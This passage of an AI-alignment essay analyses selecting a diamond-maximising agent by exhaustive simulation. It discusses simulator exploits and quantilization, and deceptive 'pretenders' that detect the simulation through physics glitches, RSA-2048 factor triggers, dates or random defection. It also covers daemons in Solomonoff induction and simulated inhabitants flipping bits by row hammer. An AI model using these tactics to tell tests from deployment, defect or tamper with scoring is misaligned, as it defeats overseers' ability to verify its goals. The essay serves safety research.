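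If an exploit needs 1,000 particular bits in the supercomputer's memory, only about one setting in 10³⁰¹ contains it. Random sampling would almost certainly miss it, but an exhaustive search would find it because it tests every setting. An exploit's rarity doesn't prevent arg max from selecting it, since arg max returns the highest score however few candidates reach it.

### Stopping at a good enough score

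Rarity matters again if the search stops early. Soto's suggestion of stopping at the first design to reach 80% of the attainable diamond was partly meant to end the search before it came across a program that could subvert the computer. If the computer tests candidates in random order, the first to reach the threshold is a random member of the group that can reach it. The chance of building an exploit is then

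number of exploits above the threshold / number of all candidates above the threshold.

A few extreme exploits of the simulator would do little harm among many designs that don't exploit it. But Kwa and colleagues note that their theorems could describe an agent that accepts any option above a threshold, so a very high threshold with heavy-tailed errors would make the exploits a problem again.

Nobody knows which kind of design would be more common at 80%. In a memory of n bits, a design that needs k particular bits and ignores the rest appears in 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ settings. If an exploit needed 1,000 bits and a general agent needed a billion, exploits would outnumber general agents by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰. General agents would be more common if the exploit worked only for an agent that could already cross galaxies, since the design would then need the agent's bits and a few more. The answer depends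 largely on the strength of the spurious effect, because a strong one might need only two nozzles to reach 80%, while a weak one would need a vast and capable industry.

The order of testing matters too. A computer that ran through the memory settings in numerical order, starting with all zeros, would test designs that fit in a few bits long before large and complex ones, so it might well find a short exploit first.

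Soto would calculate the physical limit from, for example, the volume available for diamond. The engineers could reject any candidate that scores above it, which would catch many exploits. The range between 80% and 100% of the limit covers only about a tenth of an order of magnitude. If the amount of false diamond produced by a spurious effect were equally likely to fall anywhere across thirty orders of magnitude, it would land in that range about once in 300 times. A limit on the score also rules out the runaway errors behind catastrophic Goodhart, which Kwa and colleagues say a bounded reward can prevent.

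But the engineers mustn't combine the check with arg max, because the highest scorer among the designs that pass may be an exploit that switches off its gas jets at 99.9% of the limit. An exhaustive search will include such a design. The check could also reject the designs the engineers want. A general agent that found the spurious effect inside the simulator would use it, score far above the limit and fail the test, even if it would have returned to ordinary methods in the real world. The general agents that pass would be ones that never found the effect or had some reason not to use it fully.

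Demski and Garrabrant describe a more formal way to limit a search, called quantilization. The engineers begin with a trusted distribution, a way of drawing candidates for which they are confident that the average error is at most c. They rank the candidates by score and draw one at random from the top fraction f. In the worst case, all the error belongs to candidates in that top fraction, so the expected overestimate is at most

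c/f.

With an average error of 0.001 and a top fraction f of 1%, the bound is 0.1. Stricter selection weakens the guarantee, since halving f doubles the bound.

For selection by simulation, it is hard to find a trusted distribution that contains enough good designs. Random settings of the memory have a tiny average error because nearly all of them do nothing. But if a general agent needs k particular bits, f must be around 2⁻ᵏ for the selection to consist mostly of general agents, and the bound becomes c × 2ᵏ. A distribution built around designs engineers already understand would allow a much larger f, but might not contain a general agent.

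The engineers could also try to find the best size for the search. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. If the true reward rises and then falls, there is a single best strength of selection. *Whether or Where?* (2026) offers a rule for deciding when to stop adding candidates, but the rule requires a set of cases with known true outcomes. To get those, the engineers would have to build some of the candidates, which is dangerous because each may be trying to fill the universe with diamond.

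In the setting closest to this one, robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that picking at random, with higher scorers more likely to be picked, was only modestly better than always taking the top scorer.

### Siren worlds

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong reached a similar conclusion without the statistics. He imagines an evil superintelligent AI that is only allowed to design future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about. Its keepers inspect the worlds, and if they approve one, its plan goes ahead. The AI would offer them what Armstrong calls a siren world, which seems irresistible under inspection but hides terrible suffering where the inspectors don't look. A universe is far more complicated than any inspection can cover, so the AI would have plenty of room to hide the suffering.

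Armstrong then removes the AI from the scenario. The siren worlds are still possible, so an unrestricted search through all possible worlds would eventually find one. He thinks the top of the ranking would also contain marketing worlds, which are arranged in every detail to impress the inspectors but hide no deliberate evil. A truly good world would probably rank below these, because its inhabitants would have more important things to do than show how happy they are.

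In selection by simulation, the simulator and the outcome measure replace the inspectors. A program that counts carbon bonds can't be charmed as a person can, but it will count spurious carbon, which exists only because of errors in the simulator, along with real carbon. A design devoted to producing spurious carbon would be the equivalent of a marketing world.

Armstrong recommends a weaker search. A thousand random worlds would be very unlikely to include a siren or a marketing world, but just as unlikely to include a good one. He guesses that finding good ones would take at least a trillion. He prefers to limit the options to realistic choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices about humanity's future would give 2²⁵ worlds, or about 33 million. That is few enough to make a marketing world unlikely, but an acceptable world might still be among them because people picked the choices for their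 importance. He adds the crucial condition that none of the choices may switch on an AI that is trying to pass the inspection. Selection by simulation can't easily meet that condition, since every option is a design for an AI or something like one.

One reader objected that the world scoring highest on an imperfect measure could still be the best bet, even if it was predictably a marketing world. The reader expected a random world that passed a lower threshold to be worse on average, and saw nothing in the argument to show that the highest-scoring world would do badly on the true goal. Armstrong replied that raising the measure would probably make the world do worse on that goal. If people want apples and the search maximises bananas, for example, the winning world will probably have no apples.

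Either could be right, depending on the errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the real outcome keeps rising with the score, as the reader expected. If raising the score takes resources from the real outcome, as growing apples takes land from bananas, harder selection can drive the real outcome to zero. The simulator with colliding jets of gas is closer to the second case.

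### Whether to build or study such maximisers

Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, draws a broader conclusion about AI systems in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them, for example by predicting how much diamond each would produce. If the actor aims only for a high rating, it will look for plans that fool the grader, because these can be rated higher than any plan the grader judges correctly. The same happens without an actor if a search goes through every possible plan and takes the one rated highest. In one of his examples, the grader predicts the world a hundred years ahead and counts the diamond in it. He suggests that a brute-force search would then select for errors in the prediction.

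He illustrates the alternative with two children. One cares about working hard, while the other cares only about what his mother would judge to be hard work. They behave alike when young. As the second child gets cleverer, he finds the quirks in his mother's judgement and starts to exploit them, and he has no reason to stop. The first child has no use for these quirks, because fooling his mother wouldn't count as working hard.

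Turner doesn't think a simpler goal would fix the design. He expects a sufficiently capable actor to fool a grader even if the goal is to pet dogs or play noughts and crosses, so he attributes the problem to the maximising rather than to human values. He also doesn't expect a Bayesian correction to help much, since a wide enough search would find the flaws in the prior as well. He grants that the optimizer's curse is mild in everyday life. Someone choosing between three research projects may misjudge one because of a bad mood, but the error is small and there are few options. He concludes that people should not build agents that maximise a grader's output or search all plans for the highest rating, and should aim instead for an agent that wants the diamond itself.

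Turner's criticism concerns how an agent makes its decisions, whereas selection by simulation does the exhaustive search outside the agent. The winning agent could in principle care about diamond, like the first child. But the outer optimiser does not select for caring about diamond, and in a flawed simulator such an agent could lose to one that directly exploits the flaw.

Before Turner's essay appeared, Soares defended the study of idealised maximisers while criticising Turner's plan to train an agent to seek diamonds. He pointed out that the puzzle was to build an AI that definitely optimises for a particular simple target, even if that required unrealistically simple models and unlimited computation. An AI that makes a decent amount of diamond along with other things would not solve it. Solving it, he argued, would teach something significant about how to point any intelligent system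 at a goal. He doubted that Turner's training plan would work, and thought that even a partial success would not teach this.

Turner answered that unlimited computation encourages people to think in terms of exhaustive search, which he regards as a trap, and that an agent devoted purely to diamond may be a very unnatural thing to build. He also thought advice could be useful without deep theory. For example, telling someone to use deep learning for computer vision is good advice, even though it doesn't explain how the trained network will recognise anything. The calculation about rare exploits gives some support to both Soares and Turner. The idealised search that Soares wants to study shows the danger most clearly because it is certain to find every exploit. Turner doesn't want to build anything like it for the same reason.

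## The case that a capable agent recognises the simulation

An exploit earns its score from something that could not happen in reality. A pretender is a capable agent that wants something other than diamond and understands that performing well in the simulator is the way to get built. It could earn its score by sound engineering, making diamond in ways that would also work in the real world, and still make none after the engineers build it.

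### A perfect test of behaviour

Suppose the engineers have a list of superintelligent programs and must pick one that would not kill everyone if they ran it in the real world. They know the correct utility function, which ranks outcomes exactly as they should want them ranked. They also have a magic wand that rates any decision by that function, given what the program knew when it made the decision. They can run each program in a billion simulations of their own design.

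There is a simple argument that this test would fail. Superintelligent programs tend to believe true things, so the program would probably realise that it is being simulated to check its values. It might infer this from physical laws that take suspiciously long to write down, from a situation that makes most sense as a test, or by reasoning that no human could follow. It would also realise that it has to behave well to be released. A program with quite different values would therefore look for the action that rates best on the correct utility function, just as an aligned program would, and both would get nearly perfect scores from the wand. Even after half a million simulations, the engineers would have excellent evidence of the program's intelligence but no evidence about its values.

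Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the pretence. Let π be the share of candidates that are aligned before any testing, and r the share of misaligned candidates that pass every test. If aligned candidates always pass, then the chance that a candidate is aligned, given that it passed, is

P(aligned | passed) = π / [π + r(1 − π)].

A pass favours alignment by a likelihood ratio of 1/r. If every misaligned candidate pretends to be aligned, r is 1 and the chance that a passing candidate is aligned stays at π.

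| Misaligned candidates that pass | Chance aligned, if π is 1 in a million | Chance aligned, if π is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 92% |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 2 | over 99.99% |

In this argument, π is below one in a million because human values are one peculiar set among the vast number a superintelligence could have. Engineers who released the first program to pass would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of success. Choosing the highest scorer would not improve their odds if ability is unrelated to goals, since every candidate would be equally likely to score highest.

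The weakest step is the claim that the program is bound to know it is in a simulation. A program that made one fewer mistake than the cleverest human would count as superintelligent, and it might easily miss the signs of a simulation. The lower rows of the table show that the tests become informative if most misaligned candidates fail to recognise them.

A pretender also needs a motive. In Soto's scheme the simulation covers the agent's whole future, so a pretender has to make diamond it doesn't want for the entire simulation. It gains from this only if it cares about the universe outside. In *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, an essay on agents trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Mark Xu calls agents "myopic" if they care only about the current training episode. In selection by simulation, an episode is one simulated universe. A myopic agent that wanted paperclips would make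 them in the simulator and score badly, so the search would discard it. Xu suspects that myopia is unusual, because "care about apples" is a simpler goal than "care about apples in this episode but not in others".

### How approximate physics allows a split

The argument so far would apply even to a simulator with perfect physics. Imperfect physics strengthens it, because the simulated and real worlds then look different, and an agent can act differently in each.

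A candidate's simulated score depends only on how its policy responds to observations that can occur in the simulator. Suppose a candidate observes running water, which is always smooth in the simulator and always turbulent in reality, and then picks one of ten actions. A policy assigns one action to smooth water and one to turbulent water, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 possible policies. If one action is best after smooth water, the ten policies that choose it tie for the highest score, and each takes a different action after turbulent water. The search therefore leaves the agent's action in reality to chance.

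This doesn't make the real branch harmful. Most compact programs would do something similar in both cases, since a separate rule for each would take up memory. A pretender, however, needs almost no extra memory to act differently in the two worlds, because it has one goal and one method of planning, and different actions serve that goal in each world.

Water is a realistic example. Fluids are among the hardest things to simulate convincingly, because chaos at very small scales produces so much visible structure. A strong enough agent could learn to tell images of simulated fluids from real ones. Each observation may provide only slight evidence, but the evidence accumulates. If each independent observation multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 1.000001 on average, ten million observations would turn even odds into about 22,000 to 1, and 21 million would turn them into more than a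 billion to 1. An agent that spreads across galaxies would make far more observations than that.

The agent would still need to know what to look for. A candidate that has run only in the simulator has never observed real water and may take the simulated kind for normal. Two features of Soto's scheme could help it. The search is exhaustive, so some candidates will start with an accurate description of real turbulence. The simulator also changes models in places, for example by switching to an atomic model wherever carbon is concentrated. An agent that studied carbon might find that the laws of physics changed with the amount of it nearby.

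A deceptive agent could behave well until it had proof that it was outside the simulation. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay on finding a model's hidden bad behaviour before its release, credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with an example based on RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes that was set as a public challenge because it is so hard to factor. The agent misbehaves only when it sees the factors. It can check them with a single multiplication, but its testers can't produce them, even if they know what the agent is waiting for. Someone in the real world will probably publish the factors eventually. The same method works for any condition that is easier to check than to produce.

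This version would fail if computation were unlimited, because the outer optimiser could factor the number itself, but a physical version might still work. A large enough quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly, but Soto's simulator replaces much of quantum mechanics with measured behaviour, so a simulated quantum computer might not work. An agent could make diamond until it had built a working quantum computer, which would suggest that it was not in the simulation.

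The date is a simpler trigger. If the engineers measure the diamond at one future moment and stop the simulation there, what a candidate would do afterwards doesn't affect its score. A pretender could serve them until that moment and then turn to its own projects. Soto's alternative, which averages over an endless future, would close this gap by scoring the later behaviour too.

Engineers could also try to prove that small changes in an agent's observations can't change its behaviour much. Such a proof would help only if they could also show that real observations are close enough to simulated ones for the proof to apply, and they don't know how to measure unmodelled physics.

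### Defecting at random

If the simulator is so good that everything an agent observes is equally likely in simulation and in reality, a policy cannot have separate branches for the two. The agent could still defect at random at a low rate and behave well otherwise, hoping that the defection happens in reality.

The best rate is easy to calculate. Suppose the candidate faces m simulated runs and n real ones, and behaves well in each with probability p. A single simulated defection disqualifies it. It wants to pass all m simulated runs and defect at least once in the n real ones, so it chooses p to maximise

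pᵐ(1 − pⁿ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives pⁿ = m/(m + n). If the engineers build this candidate, the chance of at least one real defection is therefore

1 − pⁿ = n/(m + n).

With a billion simulated runs and one real run, the chance of a failure in the real run is about one in a billion. With equal numbers of simulated and real runs, the chance of a real failure is one half. An agent with no strategy, which fails at some unknown fixed rate p, poses almost the same risk. If every value of p is equally likely beforehand, as *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* assumes, then after m simulated runs without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n real runs is n/(m + n + 1).

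This result is much better for the engineers than that of the Bayesian argument, entirely because the agent can't tell the runs apart. The risk grows if the agent can save its defections for the decisions that matter most. To behave well in the simulation and then defect in reality, the agent also needs a source of randomness that differs between the two. If the simulator reproduced the real world exactly, including every coin toss, a candidate that behaved well in the simulation would behave identically in reality. Soto's simulator averages over many universes that differ in small details, so its coin tosses would come out differently.

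An agent that couldn't rule out a simulation might also keep making diamond indefinitely, which would suit the engineers whatever its real goal was. Green, Gurkenglas and colleagues try to turn this uncertainty into a safeguard in *A robust pointer to human values*. They start from a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a line in the sand, backed by a simulator that doesn't exist, might restrain an AI better than a thick steel door. Their AI would want only for an agent with goals like its own to control the universe one level up, where any simulators would live. Those simulators might be testing how AI designs treat their creators before trusting one with their own world, so the AI would have a reason to treat us well. It would have this reason even if it thought a simulation unlikely, because it wouldn't care what happened if there were no higher level.

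Green and colleagues found that a hostile simulator could defeat an early version of the plan by promising to build the AI in its own universe if the AI served it in ours. They changed the goal so that such bribes would require more resources, but were still working on the problem. Their plan also requires engineers to give the AI this goal, whereas the outer optimiser accepts any goal that produces a high score.

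An ordinary pretender would stay cautious only while it doubted that its world was real. If it initially thought a simulation was a billion times more likely than reality, the 21 million slightly informative observations in the earlier example would be enough to change its mind.

### What pretence costs

An agent that only pretends to be aligned must keep checking whether it is still in the simulator, which takes computation it could have used to make diamond. In one of Xu's examples, an agent learns to drive in a simulated Earth that runs on Newton's laws. To know when to defect, it has to notice when its observations begin to follow general relativity instead. Constant checking might slow it down so much that training favours an aligned driver.

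Xu thinks that a pretender would need very little extra computation. It only has to find out eventually whether it is in a simulation, so it could check once in every hundred episodes, or wait for something like the factors of RSA-2048 to appear. Planning for a goal also doesn't necessarily take longer for an agent that doesn't share the goal, since the calculation is the same.

Such a small handicap might not affect the outcome of an ordinary search. If a sample of designs contained a thousand aligned candidates and a billion pretenders, with abilities drawn from the same normal distribution, the best pretender would on average be nearly three standard deviations ahead of the best aligned candidate. Pretending would have to reduce a design's ability by that much before the two groups were equally likely to produce the best candidate.

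An exhaustive search is more sensitive to small differences in diamond output. For any pretender that spends effort on checking whether it is in the simulator, some other setting of the memory holds the same agent with the checks removed and a fixed belief that it is. This twin would make diamond everywhere, and if the time saved yields even one more atom, arg max selects it over the pretender. The effort of pretending could therefore matter most in the search that seemed most dangerous. But if the pretender could check without losing time, say in idle moments, the two would tie. The twin might also stop making diamond on the date when it believed the simulation would end.

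### Whether aligned agents are rare

The engineers could accept that passing the simulation is weak evidence of alignment and try to start with a higher share of aligned candidates. A prior of one in a million may be far too low for agents shaped gradually by training. Such agents pick up goals that correlate with what their trainers reward, so their goals are not random picks from all possible goals.

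Xu considered gradual training at length and doubted it would work. He begins with a counting argument that sorts agents by why they pursue the training objective. Some have that objective as their own goal. Others have a goal that points to it, such as doing whatever the trainers meant. The rest are deceptive and pursue it as a means to something else. Very few goals equal the objective or point to it reliably, while a great many would give an agent reason to pursue it as a means. Xu illustrates this with an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris. Jesus wants what God wants, Martin Luther wants to do what the Bible tells him, and Blaise Pascal behaves well because he expects to go to heaven. There is only one Jesus and a few Luthers, but there are many possible Pascals, because anyone with Pascal's beliefs has the same reason to behave well.

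Gradient descent doesn't draw agents at random, so Xu asks whether it would favour the honest ones. He argues that correcting an agent's goal brings diminishing returns. Once the goal agrees with the objective in 99% of cases, only the remaining 1% push it any closer. Meanwhile, the agent keeps learning about the world, including how training works. He compares this to raising an alien baby, which may grow up before anyone has taught it human values. In his toy model, the agent becomes able to deceive at step 125, well before it has a reliable pointer to the objective, though the model's curves are illustrative, not measured.

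Trainers could look for cases where the agent's learned goal and the training objective call for different behaviour. If an agent that should pick apples has learned to take round red things off trees, they could show it red ornaments and light bulbs. Xu replies that a deceptive agent which understood the objective would handle those cases just as well. One reader objected that this reply assumes the deception it is meant to explain. A new model has no long-term goals, and it would see the ornaments before it had developed any or learned that it was in training, so its goal might already be right by the time it could deceive anyone.

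David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, also argues from the order in which an agent develops certain properties. He identifies four that an agent needs before it can be deceptively aligned, and argues that the dangerous orders are unlikely. He thinks two of the four, long-term goals and awareness of its own situation, are very unlikely to arise in pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns from a large body of data.

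The number of possible pretenders is also weak evidence until we know how a given process chooses among them. Counting functions has the same weakness. Nearly all the functions that fit a set of examples give nonsense on new ones, yet trained networks often generalise well, because training doesn't choose evenly among functions.

If the outer optimiser breaks ties for the highest score at random, the more numerous kind of design is more likely to win. The search also has no order of development that could protect against deceptive designs. Xu remarks that the simplest agent might be a deceptive one with an extremely simple goal, but he sees no path by which gradient descent would reach it. An exhaustive search doesn't need a path, because it evaluates every design. The best replies to the counting argument therefore apply to training and give little reassurance about selection by simulation.

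### Worlds without computers

Engineers could also try to keep the agent from forming the idea of a simulation. They would raise it in a sealed simulated world, sometimes called a simbox, whose inhabitants have never heard of computers. The agent could become highly intelligent there without the concepts it would need to suspect a test. Its behaviour would then be real evidence about its goals, and r in the earlier formula could fall well below 1. Existing language models would be poor candidates because they learn from text full of references to computers and AI. Some of them can tell certain tests from real use.

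The method works only if the agent learns what it knows from its surroundings. An exhaustive search would include candidates that already had the idea of a computer, however carefully the engineers built the simulated world, so they would have to restrict the search to agents that begin with almost no knowledge.

They would also have to move the agent into a world that does have computers, where it could soon work out what had happened to it. If it had acquired the right goal by then, the discovery might do no harm. But the evidence would come from a world quite unlike the one where the agent would act.

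Pretence also doesn't require the idea of a computer. The Pascal in Xu's analogy behaves well because he believes in a judge who will reward him, and people believed in such judges long before computers existed. An agent that noticed something odd about the physics of its simbox could reach a similar belief and might start behaving well for the same reason.

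## The case that agents inside the simulated universes steer the result

To score a candidate, the computer has to simulate the candidate's whole future, including everyone who lives in it. In Soto's scheme, that means the people on Earth, any AIs they build, and any civilisations that evolve elsewhere. The fourth view is that some of these inhabitants could influence which design the engineers build. Soto calls this the most worrisome problem for his proposal.

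An inhabitant has advantages over a pretender. A pretender is the design under test, so it has to fit in the box, whereas a civilisation elsewhere in the simulation might have whole galaxies to work with. Some inhabitants would also hardly need to look for evidence that they were simulated. The simulation begins before anyone builds the box, so it contains engineers who build one and know what it is for. Even a memory of only a thousand bits would result in about 10³⁰¹ simulated versions of each engineer, compared with one real one.

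Like a pretender, an inhabitant would need a reason to care about the world outside. Its goals might cover any universe it can affect, or it might want to help its real counterpart.

### If only a score leaves the simulation

During testing, each simulation returns a single number, so an inhabitant who wants the engineers to build candidate d has to raise its score, S(d), by making more of whatever the measure counts as diamond. Suppose the best design would score 80 without any inhabitant's help, and another would score 70 but leave a certain civilisation in control of its galaxy. If that civilisation makes 11 extra units of diamond, the second design scores 81 and is selected.

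Soto sees no harm in this, because the engineers want only diamond and would get 81 units instead of 80. The earlier guarantee, R(w) ≥ R(b) − 2ε, supports him, since S(d) already includes everything the inhabitants do. If the simulator and the measure are both exact, ε is zero and no inhabitant can make the engineers worse off.

The engineers can lose if some of the extra diamond would not appear in reality. If only a fraction q of it would, they get 70 + 11q, which is less than 80 when q is below about 0.91. The civilisation might have made a form of carbon that passes for diamond, or it might have used a spurious effect. Its real counterpart might also refuse to make any, because the simulated civilisation made diamond to influence the engineers' choice, and they have already chosen by the time the box opens in the real world.

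A civilisation trying to steer the result is probably more likely to make false diamond than real diamond. If a design already turns most of the carbon within reach into diamond, the civilisation can't make much more real diamond than that design does, but there may be no such limit on false diamond.

Inhabitants also weaken Soto's compactness argument, which counts against exploits that depend on a lot of local detail. A civilisation could gather that detail itself, build whatever apparatus the exploit needed, and adjust it in each perturbed copy. The box would only have to contain a design that the civilisation wanted to win.

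### If physicists inspect the simulated universes

Before the computer tests any candidates, physicists have to settle on the laws and the starting state, which they would do partly by examining simulated universes. This exposes them to far more information than a score does. A score might take up 64 bits, while a colour image with a million pixels holds about 24 million bits, enough for a long and persuasive message. Soto's deliberately absurd example is a universe whose stars spell out a divine threat to anyone who doesn't stop the search.

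The physicists could protect themselves by looking only at averages or very small regions, but this would make their work much harder. Soto thinks having the computer pick out universes that seem interesting would be especially dangerous. "Interesting" is a natural idea, so an inhabitant could guess that someone might be looking for it and arrange to be noticed. Few inhabitants would think to imitate an arbitrary fact such as the concentration of a gas at one sensor on one afternoon. Soto would therefore prefer the physicists to search only for universes that match such records, though he describes this as speculation.

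Soto also considers using simulated copies of the physicists' brains, which could do all the work in one run of the computer. That would expose the copies to an even larger search. A second copy could watch the first for signs of manipulation, and others could watch the second. He expects these arrangements to prevent some failures and perhaps create new ones.

Engineers could instead exclude the most dangerous inhabitants. *Counterfactual civilization simulation version 1.0*, which relies on a simulated human civilisation, would simulate only a sphere around the sun, to keep out expanding alien civilisations and distant superintelligences. The civilisation would have to show that it was still alive by sending enough photons of a specified frequency out of the Earth's atmosphere. If it failed to do so for a century, the simulation would stop and return an error message with a few snapshots.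 Soto can't simulate so small a region, because he wants to count diamond across the universe. Even the smaller simulation contains the civilisation itself, which can trigger the snapshots by not sending the photons.

Soto's fallback is to search mathematical universes for any that contain the recorded sensor data, and this search is more vulnerable to manipulation by agents inside those universes. A civilisation in a very different universe could make its universe match by writing the data out somewhere, if it had worked out what they were. Soto would try to discount patterns that arise by chance, but the civilisation would have produced this one deliberately.

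The same worry applies to Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that AIXI uses. It gives each program that reproduces the data so far a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. These weights are known as the universal prior. In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano says he is pretty convinced that Solomonoff induction has a problem with "daemons", agents with their own goals that arise inside a process of search or prediction. A daemon might predict accurately at first, because only accurate predictors survive, and then give false predictions when doing so would serve its goals. People who accept this argument call the universal prior malign.

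Evan Hubinger sets out the reasoning in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). Given enough computation, a very short program can describe a powerful optimiser with a simple goal. For a hard enough task, the shortest program that succeeds is probably one of these. Many such optimisers would perform well because being selected would serve their goals, and we would share hardly any of those goals.

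If the daemon's program were ten bits shorter than the honest one, it would start with 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) times the weight. Past data could never reduce that advantage while both programs predicted perfectly. A daemon's program might be longer because it needs a goal as well as a model of the world, but nobody has proved that it must be. A daemon might also work out for itself details that an honest program has to store.

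Soto's main plan avoids part of the problem because the physicists write the laws by hand, which excludes universes with entirely foreign physics. The problem remains for civilisations that live under familiar laws.

### If the simulation can affect the computer

A computer's own computations can also disturb its hardware. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in the neighbouring row, which attackers exploit in row hammer attacks. An inhabitant that knew how the hardware stored its universe might be able to cause such a pattern of reads and change a stored score. An exact measure of diamond would not help, because the favoured design would win on the altered score.

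Soto thinks the first search on a physical machine would probably take over or disable the computer, which is one reason he wants to stop early. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, describes a general form of this problem in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*. An agent whose goal refers only to an idealised computer will guard against attacks that are possible on that computer and ignore the row hammer.

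### A rocket designed by aliens

In an earlier essay, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), Taylor uses a simple model in which a host agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune. The host can think about rockets, or it can simulate an alien civilisation and ask for a design. The aliens may have good reason to provide a design that works, but they could include robots in it that are programmed to serve the aliens' values. Taylor finds it odd that the host could do better by thinking about aliens who think about rockets than by thinking about rockets itself.

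In the model, a design is a string of bits, x. A hash function h scrambles x so thoroughly that the only practical way to find a string with a particular kind of output is to try strings until one works.

- The rocket works if h(x) begins with 100 zeros, and fails otherwise.
- The rocket is treacherous if the first bit of x is 1.

The host gains utility if the rocket works and loses a smaller amount if it is treacherous. For example, a working rocket could add 2 and treachery could subtract 1. The aliens prefer a working rocket that serves their values. They know two strings that work, one honest and one treacherous, while the host knows neither. Both sides follow causal decision theory, meaning each chooses whatever will have the best effects from its own point of view.

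The aliens send the treacherous string. The host computes its hash, sees the 100 zeros, and builds the rocket, because a treacherous rocket is worth 1 and no rocket is worth 0. The host knows the rocket is treacherous because it can read the first bit, but changing that bit would scramble the hash and almost certainly leave a rocket that fails. Finding an honest design would take the host about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts on average, or some 40 trillion years at a billion attempts a second.

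The host gets the worse rocket only because the aliens know a logical fact that it doesn't, namely which strings work. If the host knew this too, it would ignore their message and choose the honest design. Taylor points out that the host is running the aliens, so the computation behind their knowledge happens inside it. She concludes that an ideal agent should in principle be able to learn whatever they learn. The main obstacle would be a fact that is most efficiently discovered by simulating agents with different values, but that the host can't extract from their thoughts.

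Commenters doubted that the extraction would take little computation. One compared the aliens to an algorithm that its user only partly understands. Solving a problem exactly might take 2ⁿ steps, while the algorithm finds an approximate answer in n² steps, with a small bias in an unknown direction. For n = 100, that is about 10³⁰ steps against 10,000. Fully understanding the algorithm might take as long as solving the problem exactly, and a user with enough computing power to do that wouldn't need the algorithm.

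Taylor's sequel withdraws part of her conclusion. She expects the most efficient agents to have daemons and to use some of their resources for an "immune system" against them. A daemon that took over would need defences against its own daemons, just as a cancer that took over a whale would have to find food and resist further cancers. The resources needed for defence could add up if an agent consists of subagents within subagents. If extra security multiplied resource use by 1.1 at each of ten levels, the total would be about 2.6 times as high. One reader doubted that a well-built mind would develop sophisticated daemons at all, since the human visual system never seems to attempt a takeover.

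Unlimited computing power would solve the host's problem by making it possible to try every string and see which ones work. Yet Christiano attributes the daemons in Solomonoff induction to "too much compute". There, the searcher needs to know which universe we live in, which computation can't settle. A larger search of possible universes finds more that fit the same observations, including some with daemons.

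### Whether the smallest circuit could contain a daemon

Christiano suspects that a search which selected only for efficiency would not produce daemons. He asks whether a daemon could be the smallest Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that solves a task, such as predicting a person's behaviour to a certain accuracy. Intuitively it could not, because a daemon has to consider whether predicting well serves its goals, and a smaller circuit could leave out that step and just predict well. The pretender's twin, which makes diamond without checking where it is, saves computation in the same way.

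The intuition is hard to prove, partly because "daemon" has no exact definition. The natural proof would show how to cut the unnecessary reasoning out of any daemon, but the parts of a circuit can be so entangled, or even deliberately encrypted, that no efficient procedure could find the smaller version. A proof would therefore have to show that a smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to construct it.

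Hubinger argues that the smallest circuit can be deceptive, given two assumptions. Take a set of tasks such as classifying an image with the help of some training examples. He assumes that the smallest circuit with a certain average performance across the set works by training a model and then running it, and that on at least one task the trained model is deceptive. He then combines the k tasks into one, which begins by choosing a task at random and never switches. If Jᵢ is the circuit's performance on task i, its expected performance on the combined task is

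(1/k) Σ Jᵢ,

which is just its average across the set. The same circuit is therefore the smallest that reaches the required level, and it still runs a deceptive model when the difficult task comes up.

In a sense this circuit is aimed at the right goal. Selection has made the circuit small but doesn't put the same pressure on the models it trains, and the fastest search won't necessarily find the model that runs fastest. Hubinger leaves open whether some other objective could extend the pressure to those models.

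One commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the fact that the circuit trains models. The proof shows that a bad case in a set of tasks implies a bad single task, but it assumes the bad case. Another commenter asked why the smallest circuit would learn anything, when it could identify the task and apply a built-in solution. Hubinger replied that built-in solutions take up gates, so with enough tasks a learning method should be smaller. For example, he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent at finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The commenter agreed that a lookup table would lose but still expected specialised rules to beat learning, and neither of them proved their claim.

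Some tasks require simulating an adversary. A circuit that predicts a hostile opponent's moves has to reproduce what the opponent would do, and an opponent who knew about the prediction could choose moves to exploit it. An accurate simulator of a universe with hostile inhabitants also has to reproduce their behaviour, so engineers could not remove them by choosing the smallest program that simulates the universe accurately.

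## What selection does with physics the simulator leaves out

If the simulator leaves out some physics, the search might return the right kind of design with a lower yield than the real world allows, or a different kind of design that makes no diamond. Which one it returns depends on whether the missing effect would have helped the candidates, harmed them, or changed something the simulator doesn't record.

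### Real effects that would have helped

Soto points out that the physics stays fixed once the search begins. Suppose some undiscovered fact would let an agent pack diamond more tightly. A candidate that relied on this fact would do badly in the simulator, where the fact is false, so the search would discard that candidate. Soto hopes the physicists will already have found the useful facts but accepts that they may miss some.

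If missing effects of this kind are the simulator's only fault, it never overrates a candidate, so S(d) ≤ R(d) for every d. With w as the winner and b as the candidate with the best real outcome,

R(w) ≥ S(w) ≥ S(b).

The engineers therefore get at least as much diamond as the simulator predicted. Compared with using the best design, they lose at most R(b) − S(b), the amount by which the simulator underestimates that design. Suppose the winner scores 80, while the best design scores 40 but would really make 120 units. The engineers get at least 80 units, so they lose at most 40. Under this assumption, the only harm from missing physics is the lost yield, and nobody can say how large that loss is without knowing the physics.

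### Circuits evolved on real hardware

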